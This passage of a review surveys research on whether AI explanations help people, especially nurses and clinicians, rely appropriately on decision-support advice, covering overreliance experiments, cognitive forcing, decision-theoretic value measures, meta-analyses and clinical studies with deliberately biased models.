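| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was just significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have followed the AI more often, because then relative self-reliance would have dropped significantly too. This argument is too strong because, judging by the standard errors, the true drop could have been as large as ten percentage points, about the size of the gain. The participants were also little better than chance at the task, so they had few grounds for rejecting an explanation.

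*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows the trade-off more clearly. People who saw explanations containing examples accepted more of the AI's corrections than people whose explanations showed only influential features, but they resisted fewer of its mistakes than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the drop in resistance to mistakes, called relative self-reliance, could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

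*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a summary figure can mislead. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations increased adherence by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

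Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or examples among the methods that had no overall effect on appropriate reliance. Only 2 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested people with relevant expertise, so the review provides little evidence about nurses.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Explanations can expose an AI's bad reasoning only if people examine each one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely do this and instead decide whether to follow the advice based on a general impression of the AI's competence. An explanation can improve that impression just by being there, since an adviser who gives reasons seems to know the subject.

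*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. For the ten patients whom both the nurse and the AI got wrong, an explanation could make the nurse more certain of her mistake, and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would not measure that effect.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple calculation shows why a busy nurse might not check:

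time per error prevented = time per check / (share of advice that is wrong × share of errors the check catches).

An explanation has to make errors easy to find as well as being quick to read. If 10% of the advice is wrong and a five-minute check of each piece catches half the errors, users spend 100 minutes checking for each error they catch. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute, while still catching half the errors, reduces this to 20 minutes. But if the one-minute check catches only one error in ten, users again spend 100 minutes per error caught.

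Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

People overrelied more on suggestions without explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance in either, but they reduced it in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, and made people more accurate there. Solving one of those mazes alone takes a lot of effort, but following a highlighted path until it hits a wall is fairly easy.

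The researchers then gave people the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". Checking these directions takes much more work, and people who received them overrelied as much as people with no explanation.

In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that people can avoid overreliance entirely when errors are obvious. The design would not be useful in a hospital, because software that could detect its own errors this reliably could withhold the wrong advice.

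Money mattered too. People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The experiments are good evidence that earlier studies often failed because their explanations took as much effort to check as the task itself. But a maze is unusually well suited to explanations, because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen and a line through a wall is always an error. When a chart shows that fast breathing added 18 points to a patient's score, nothing on the chart would reveal a mistake as clearly as a line through a wall does. An explanation that cites a reading the nurse can repeat is easier to check.

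### Making people think first

If people don't check the AI's advice, a designer can try to make them do so through cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. A comparison group had no AI.

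These are the results for identifying the ingredient:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, and the three versions worked about equally well. But when the AI was wrong, people who used it with forcing were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve accuracy over all meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that it also made people follow correct suggestions less often, which cancelled the benefit. On a ward, forcing could still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion of "stable" does more harm than ignoring a correct one.

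Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole answer right, including the replacement, 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The other participants did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is another reason not to choose an aid by its user ratings.

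Researchers also ask people to decide first because Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require an initial judgement. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of procedure. Their participants may therefore have overrelied less than a nurse would when an alert arrives before she has formed an opinion. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest it may explain why people in their own experiment accepted so few corrections.

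Another option is to change the AI's role. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that provided analysis and one that acted as devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and the recommender did the reverse. The analyst reduced both, but only when the AI's performance was poor. A hospital would need to know how well its AI performs before choosing a role for it.

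### Explanations from language models

Explanations are especially hard to check when they are written in fluent prose. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people who read long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The hope is that sceptical users will read the explanations more critically, and that the explanations will stop them from rejecting good advice. The software would first have to work out how much each user trusts it, which is difficult because people's trust ratings only loosely match their behaviour.

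*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, examines which features of a language model's answer affect people's reliance on it. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. The researchers add that unreliable sources or broken links would presumably not help.

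A source helps if it lets the reader discover that the advice is wrong, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing, as it did for the physicians who gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong ones.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If an explanation describes a patient's breathing as normal and then lists fast breathing as the main concern, the nurse has good reason to double-check. Developers generally try to remove such contradictions, but if a model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, its users have fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

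### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn to distrust a bad tool by seeing what happens to their patients. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

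Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
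| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels throughout and still believed them at the end. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Their opinions of the AI didn't explain this, since physicians in the first experiment who rated it as less reliable followed its labels about as much as the others did.

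Part of the reason may be that physicians who followed the labels saw little evidence against them. In the second experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of those 23 recover, which looks like success. Only the untreated patients could show that people recovered just as often without the drug, and there were only about seven.

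The physicians' behaviour may have been more reasonable than it looks. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and they didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The physicians saw only labels, so we can't tell from the experiments whether an explanation would have helped or made things worse.

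Following an alert on a hospital ward can also make it hard to tell whether the alert was right. If the response team comes and the patient is well a few hours later, the nurse can't tell whether the team saved him or the alert was false.

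## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation can change which advice a nurse follows without making her patients any better off. To find out whether it helps patients, a hospital has to score her final decisions by their consequences, with and without the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the difference between the two scores the behavioural value of the explanation. The paper also shows how to calculate, before anyone uses an explanation, the largest gain it could bring.

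### The value of information

Guo and colleagues first define the decision by listing the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff for each combination of action and state. They also need data on how often each piece of information the person might see occurs together with each state.

In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy has a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not taking one has the same fixed value either way, because nobody then learns whether the patient has the disease. Suppose this value is 0.5 and 30% of patients have the disease.

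A doctor who knows only these figures scores an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 per patient if she takes a biopsy from everyone and 0.5 if she takes none, so the best she can do is 0.5. If she knew who was ill, she would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. No information can therefore raise her average score by more than 0.15 per patient.

Real information falls somewhere in between. Suppose the patient's record, used as well as possible, works like a test that is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and negative for 90% of those without it. For 100 patients:

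| Record suggests | Ill | Not ill | Chance of disease | Best action | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24 | 7 | 77% | Biopsy | 24 |
| No disease | 6 | 63 | 9% | No biopsy | 34.5 |

The total is 58.5, or 0.585 per patient, so the record is worth 0.585 − 0.5 = 0.085. Guo and colleagues call a score like 0.585 the rational benchmark. It belongs to an imaginary decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and always picks the action with the highest average payoff:

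rational benchmark = average, over everything she might see, of the payoff from the best action given what she sees

value of information = rational benchmark − best payoff without the information.

No real person with the same information can beat the benchmark on average.

The record's value depends on the payoffs as well as its contents. If the biopsy is dangerous, avoiding it might have a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The doctor should then take a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 80%. Even when the record suggests disease, the chance is only 77%, so she should never take one. The record therefore has no value to her, and neither would an explanation that helped her read it perfectly. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients, and recommend repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs when the right ones are unclear.

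### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Now give the imaginary decision-maker the full record and the AI's output. Guo and colleagues prove that adding an explanation would not raise her score:

benchmark with record, output and explanation = benchmark with record and output.

The software computes the explanation from the record and the output, so a given record and output can have only one explanation. For someone who already has both, seeing the explanation can't change the probability of disease or the best action. By the same argument, the AI's output adds nothing for someone who already has everything the AI used.

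This applies only to someone who can work out everything the record implies, so it doesn't prove that explanations are useless. A doctor reading 200 values at two in the morning can't work all of that out. If an explanation helps her, it must be by helping her use the information already in the record.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help a doctor. She may take in the record imperfectly, and an explanation could make the important readings easier to find. Or she may understand the evidence but choose badly under pressure, and an explanation could help her judge whether to adopt the AI's answer. Both require some knowledge of medicine. Someone who doesn't know how the readings relate to the disease can't judge the explanation, and can benefit only if it directly states something like the chance that the AI is right.

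The proof also assumes that the person has all of the AI's inputs, and a nurse often doesn't. A chart of contributions might include a laboratory result that she hasn't opened yet, but she could also learn of it from a simple list of new results.

### Three values

Guo and colleagues use the benchmark to define three quantities:

theoretic value = benchmark with the record − best payoff without it

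human-complementary value = benchmark with the record − benchmark with only the person's own decisions

behavioural value = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it.

The theoretic value depends only on the decision, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is very small, no explanation is worth testing. The human-complementary value subtracts what people already get from the record without the explanation.

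Suppose doctors who see the record and the AI's output take biopsies from 18 of the 30 patients with the disease and 7 of the 70 without it. Their payoff is 18 + 75 × 0.5 = 55.5, or 0.555 per patient. The human-complementary value is 0.585 − 0.555 = 0.030. The hospital then adds an explanation, and the doctors biopsy three more patients with the disease and no more without it. Their payoff rises to 21 + 72 × 0.5 = 57, or 0.570 per patient. The behavioural value is 0.570 − 0.555 = 0.015, half of the human-complementary value.

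The explanation achieved a gain of 0.015 out of a possible 0.030, so even a perfect explanation would add only another 0.015. A developer who saw only the first figure might spend another year improving the explanation.

The behavioural value can also be larger than the theoretic value. For example, very cautious doctors might take biopsies from 27 of the 30 ill patients and 35 of the 70 others. They would score 27 + 38 × 0.5 = 46, or 0.46 per patient, which is worse than never taking a biopsy. An explanation that raised their score to 0.58 would have a behavioural value of 0.12, even though the whole record is worth only 0.085. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as evidence of a badly designed test, because just telling people how common the disease is could have produced some of the gain.

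The researchers tried the calculation on hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart dysfunction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information. They then measured how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation alone. Examples of similar past patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations were far less informative than the full record. No doctor took part, and the "human" decisions came from a rule that the researchers applied to radiology reports, so the exercise demonstrates the method but is not evidence about clinicians.

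### Two studies, scored again

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the reanalysis, heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing two similar reviews (one genuine and one fake) raised it by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7.

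These gains mean little without knowing what the comparison group saw. Lai and Tan had one group with no AI and another that saw the AI's answer without an explanation:

| Participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and its true accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |

Compared with the group that saw only the AI's answer, the heatmap group scored 10.6 points higher and the group shown similar reviews scored 7.8 points higher. Guo and colleagues' figures are close to these, so they measure what the explanations added to the AI's advice. The heatmap group scored 21.4 points higher than people who had no AI.

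The random heatmaps are harder to explain. They highlighted arbitrary words, yet they produced about two-thirds of the benefit of real ones. The likely reason is that any highlighting made people follow the AI more often, and the AI was far better at the task than they were. If people follow the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, then

expected accuracy = share followed × 0.87 + share not followed × 0.13.

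People who saw real heatmaps followed the AI 78.7% of the time. If they had followed good and bad advice equally often, their expected accuracy would have been 71.2%. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so telling good advice from bad can account for only about one percentage point. Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was right only 50% of the time. Even these participants were more accurate than those who saw the AI's answers with no accuracy figure.

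Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones, and concluded that the real ones conveyed something useful. That may be true, but people would have scored 87% by ignoring the heatmaps and following the AI every time.

In the other experiment, from a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. The only clear effect was a drop in accuracy on beer reviews when the explanations highlighted the evidence for both possible answers (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to −0.01).

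Bansal's comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, so it was harder for explanations to improve on that baseline than on the one in the hotel study. Bansal and colleagues had also chosen an AI about as accurate as their participants, so following it more often would not help by itself. Guo and colleagues add that the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. They argue that their method would have predicted the lack of benefit. Their argument is plausible, since most people can tell whether a review is positive, but they made the calculation four years after the results came out.

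### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

When people with AI advice score below the benchmark, they may be following it too often or too rarely. Or they may be following it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives each problem its own measure:

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at the person's rate of following) / room for improvement

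discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate of following − actual score) / room for improvement.

The room for improvement is the gap between the best possible score and the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

The AI could correct the nurse on 20 of her 100 patients and mislead her on 10. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about the other 10. If she always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's, she would get 90 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

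| | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when they disagree | 20 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Best score at that rate | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the advice alone, she follows the AI as often as she should, but six of those 20 times it is wrong, and she rejects it six times when it is right. Telling her to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem, which is that she follows it in the wrong cases. The last column shows a limitation of measuring discrimination loss. Someone who always follows the AI has none, because she never tries to tell right advice from wrong. A fall in discrimination loss is therefore an improvement only if reliance loss doesn't rise to replace it.

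The paper applies these measures to another task from Bansal's study, in which people answered questions from the law school admission test. Explanations had made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so an explanation that only lowered their trust in the AI would have left most of that loss.

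For the hotel reviews, by contrast, even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by combining people's judgements with the AI's, because the people had so little to add. No explanation could therefore have produced much complementary performance there. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap, with about the same reliance loss.

### Can the person check the answer?

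Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. A faithful account of the AI's reasoning doesn't always help with this, and an unfaithful one can help if it happens to point to good evidence.

They give a striking example of what verification can do. A person has to name what is in a picture from 1,000 options and is right 80% of the time. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations show perfectly whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's answer in those 10% of cases and solves the rest alone:

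0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A very poor AI has made a good worker slightly better, because its mistakes do no harm.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In five of them, people given explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone, and in all five the explanation helped people check the answer. The tasks included mazes, trivia and questions about Wikipedia articles. In three other tests, people given explanations also did better than both, but people also did so when shown only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Most of the remaining explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. The pattern is suggestive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, so it still needs a new test.

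Whether people can use an explanation to check an AI's answer depends on the question as much as on the format. If the question is when someone was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can be enough. But people can't tell whether a reviewer liked a film from one highlighted phrase, because the reviewer may say the opposite in the next paragraph. Similarly, a path drawn through a maze shows that there is a way out, but not that it is the shortest one. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to check that.

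They see two further problems when an explanation describes the AI's reasoning. The AI can be wrong for a believable reason, in which case nothing in the explanation looks suspicious. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

Predictions about the future are especially hard to verify, so on Fok and Weld's account, explanations should help less with early-warning scores than with, for example, a suspected fracture on an X-ray.

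Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer if it is correlated with the answer or with the AI's errors. Suppose a nurse has learned that alerts based almost entirely on the pulse are usually false, because pain and anxiety also raise it. A chart shows that tonight's alert is based almost entirely on the pulse. She hasn't verified that the patient is stable, but she has good reason to lower her estimate of the risk. Even a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, which contains nothing about this patient, could help by prompting her to rely more on what she has seen at the bedside.

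The reply is correct in principle, and it is too strong to claim that only verification can ever help. But Fok and Weld mainly describe what happens in practice, and they treat verification as a matter of degree. Guo and colleagues' argument also depends on the nurse knowing that pulse-driven alerts are unreliable. If nobody has told her this, and she rarely learns which alerts were false, the chart can't help her in this way.

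### Why the comparison changes the answer

Reviews that pool the results of many experiments seem to reach conflicting conclusions, mostly because they compare different things. The nurse with 100 patients gets 70 decisions right alone, 78 with the AI's advice, and 80 with the advice and an explanation. The AI alone also gets 80 right.

| Advice and explanation compared with | Difference | Question it answers |
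|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | +10 | Should the hospital install the tool at all? |
| Nurse with advice only | +2 | Should the tool include the explanation? |
| Better of nurse alone and AI alone | 0 | Do they achieve complementary performance? |

The gain over unaided people has two parts:

gain over unaided people = gain from the advice + gain from the explanation.

Here the advice accounts for eight of the ten extra correct decisions. Without an advice-only group, researchers would credit the explanation with all ten. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that AI predictions generally made people more accurate and that explanations had no conclusive further benefit. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improved decisions.

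Complementary performance is a demanding standard, and a hospital doesn't always need to meet it. If the law or good practice requires a nurse to make the decision, the AI can't decide alone, and an explanation that raises her score from 78 to 80 is still useful. But if she and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, the hospital should know that her involvement leads to wrong decisions for some patients that the AI alone would have got right.

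### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses express results from different tasks on a common scale. The usual measure is Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with the aid − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean five more correct decisions per 100, and a g of 0.1 would mean one more.

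The best known of these analyses is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It draws 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments reported in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but many of those effect sizes come from the same experiments. *Explain To Decide* (2023) likewise counts 44 studies in the work that Schemmer's team published in 2022, though they come from only nine papers.

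*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, looking specifically at explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed up their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

| Meta-analysis | Against unaided people | Against people with AI advice only | Against the better of person and AI |
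|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | – | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.09 | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | – | −0.35 |

Only Haag's rows of evidence separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI advice. He found a benefit of 0.52 over unaided people, with 4,589 participants, and 0.09 over AI advice alone, with 7,706 participants. The benefit over AI advice alone is statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16, but it is less than a fifth of the benefit over unaided people. Schemmer's team also found a small benefit over AI advice alone, but it was not significant, perhaps because they had so few papers.

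Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. However, some of the "advice only" groups also saw the AI's confidence, which would understate the benefit of explanations over a bare answer.

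The format of the explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures are too imprecise to rank the formats. *Explain To Decide* reports that Schemmer's team found larger effects for text than for tables of data, which is discouraging for tools that use vital signs and laboratory results. All of Haag's studies measured the share of correct answers, so an explanation that prevented one false alarm but caused one missed deterioration would appear harmless.

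Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference in results between experiments that explained the AI's advice and experiments that gave the advice alone. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it compared separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

The same objection applies to a more favourable result in their 2026 analysis, where AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.002). The researchers tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests, and warn that none shows cause and effect. The gains are also measured against unaided people, so they could be larger in experiments with explanations simply because the AI in those experiments gave better advice.

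### When people and AI do better together

The negative figures in the last column show that complementary performance is uncommon, but the average combines two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

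If that is right, a hospital should expect to gain more from combining an AI with experienced nurses than with people who know little about the task. The benefit should shrink as the AI improves, because more of the nurses' objections will be mistaken. The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from newer, generative systems, but it is based on only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

### Explanations with feedback

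Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use the explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and participants were never told the right answers. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each case.

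Berger and colleagues compared the results with the better of the person alone and the AI alone:

| Explanations shown | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This fits the example of the pulse-driven alerts, because a nurse who regularly finds out which alerts were false can learn what a misleading chart looks like.

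The evidence is still limited. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on only 24 results. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the other factors from the 2024 paper in turn, and the direction of the effect did not change, but they say that only experiments can settle the question.

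They also point out that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, as it usually is on a ward. A hospital could give nurses better feedback in training by having them work through past cases with the tool's alerts and explanations, and showing them after each case what happened to the patient.

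## Tests with clinicians, nurses and pilots

Professionals should get more from an explanation than online volunteers, because they know enough to notice when the reasons don't fit the case. Most experiments can't test this, since they recruit people with no training in the task. In a smaller number, researchers have given advice to working clinicians, nursing students and pilots, often including some wrong advice.

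### Heatmaps on a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied whether a heatmap would help hospital clinicians notice when a model had learned a bad shortcut. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn the shortcut that being female lowers the risk.

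The study, published in JAMA in 2023, involved 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They worked through up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

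On six more cases, the clinicians also saw a model's rating for each disease, and half of them saw a heatmap of the X-ray too. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these cases. For the other three, the researchers had trained it to be biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

| Model | Change in accuracy, rating only | Change in accuracy, rating and heatmap |
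|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was judging by age, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Clinicians who followed up on this clue would have had good reason to ignore the rating, but most apparently didn't follow it up. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. That is hard with a chest X-ray, which flattens ribs and lungs into one picture. A bright patch over a rib could mean that the model was using the bone or the lung behind it.

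Heatmaps may give some protection against bias. They reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even with heatmaps, clinicians who saw the biased model were clearly less accurate than they had been without AI. When clinicians used the standard model, heatmaps raised their accuracy by an extra 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

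Each clinician also saw only three biased ratings, so a pattern would have been hard to notice. A clinician who used the model for a month might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in all her oldest patients, but by then she might have stopped looking at the heatmaps.

A later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked when an AI gave safe or unsafe advice. The doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin they could examine and an experimenter who played the nurse. They prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and could revise the prescription after seeing an AI recommendation with explanations. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have noticed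 a problem without turning to the explanations to identify it.

### A red bar that outweighed the evidence

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to the nurse's problem on the surgical ward. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and decided how worried to be about each patient. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

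The participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to have an emergency and low ratings to the others. Suppose a group without AI gives emergency patients an average of 7 and the others an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to roughly 4.8. A 100% decline would close it, and the nurses could no longer tell the two groups apart. A 120% decline would bring the gap to about −0.6, meaning the nurses would worry more about the other patients than about the emergency patients.

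Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that highlighting data also steers people towards the algorithm's assessment.

The display may explain why the annotations didn't help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed the other information even when the highlighted data did not support it. The bar also gave the nurses a direct answer to the question they were asked, whereas they had to interpret the annotations. A nurse who sees "85% chance of an emergency" can easily turn that into a rating of 8 or 9.

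The algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses assessed easily without it, and its misleading predictions made nurses misjudge those patients too. Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that the prediction changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't attribute the errors to laziness or to a conscious decision to let the AI choose.

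Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would behave. Participants also could not look at the patient in person. The percentages are for the best and worst predictions, so they do not estimate what would happen on an average shift.

### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues call their method joint activity testing. A hospital would first choose a range of difficult past cases, including some where the tool performs well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails badly. Staff would then assess those cases with and without the tool. The hospital would report results separately for each level of the tool's performance, because an average can hide the failures.

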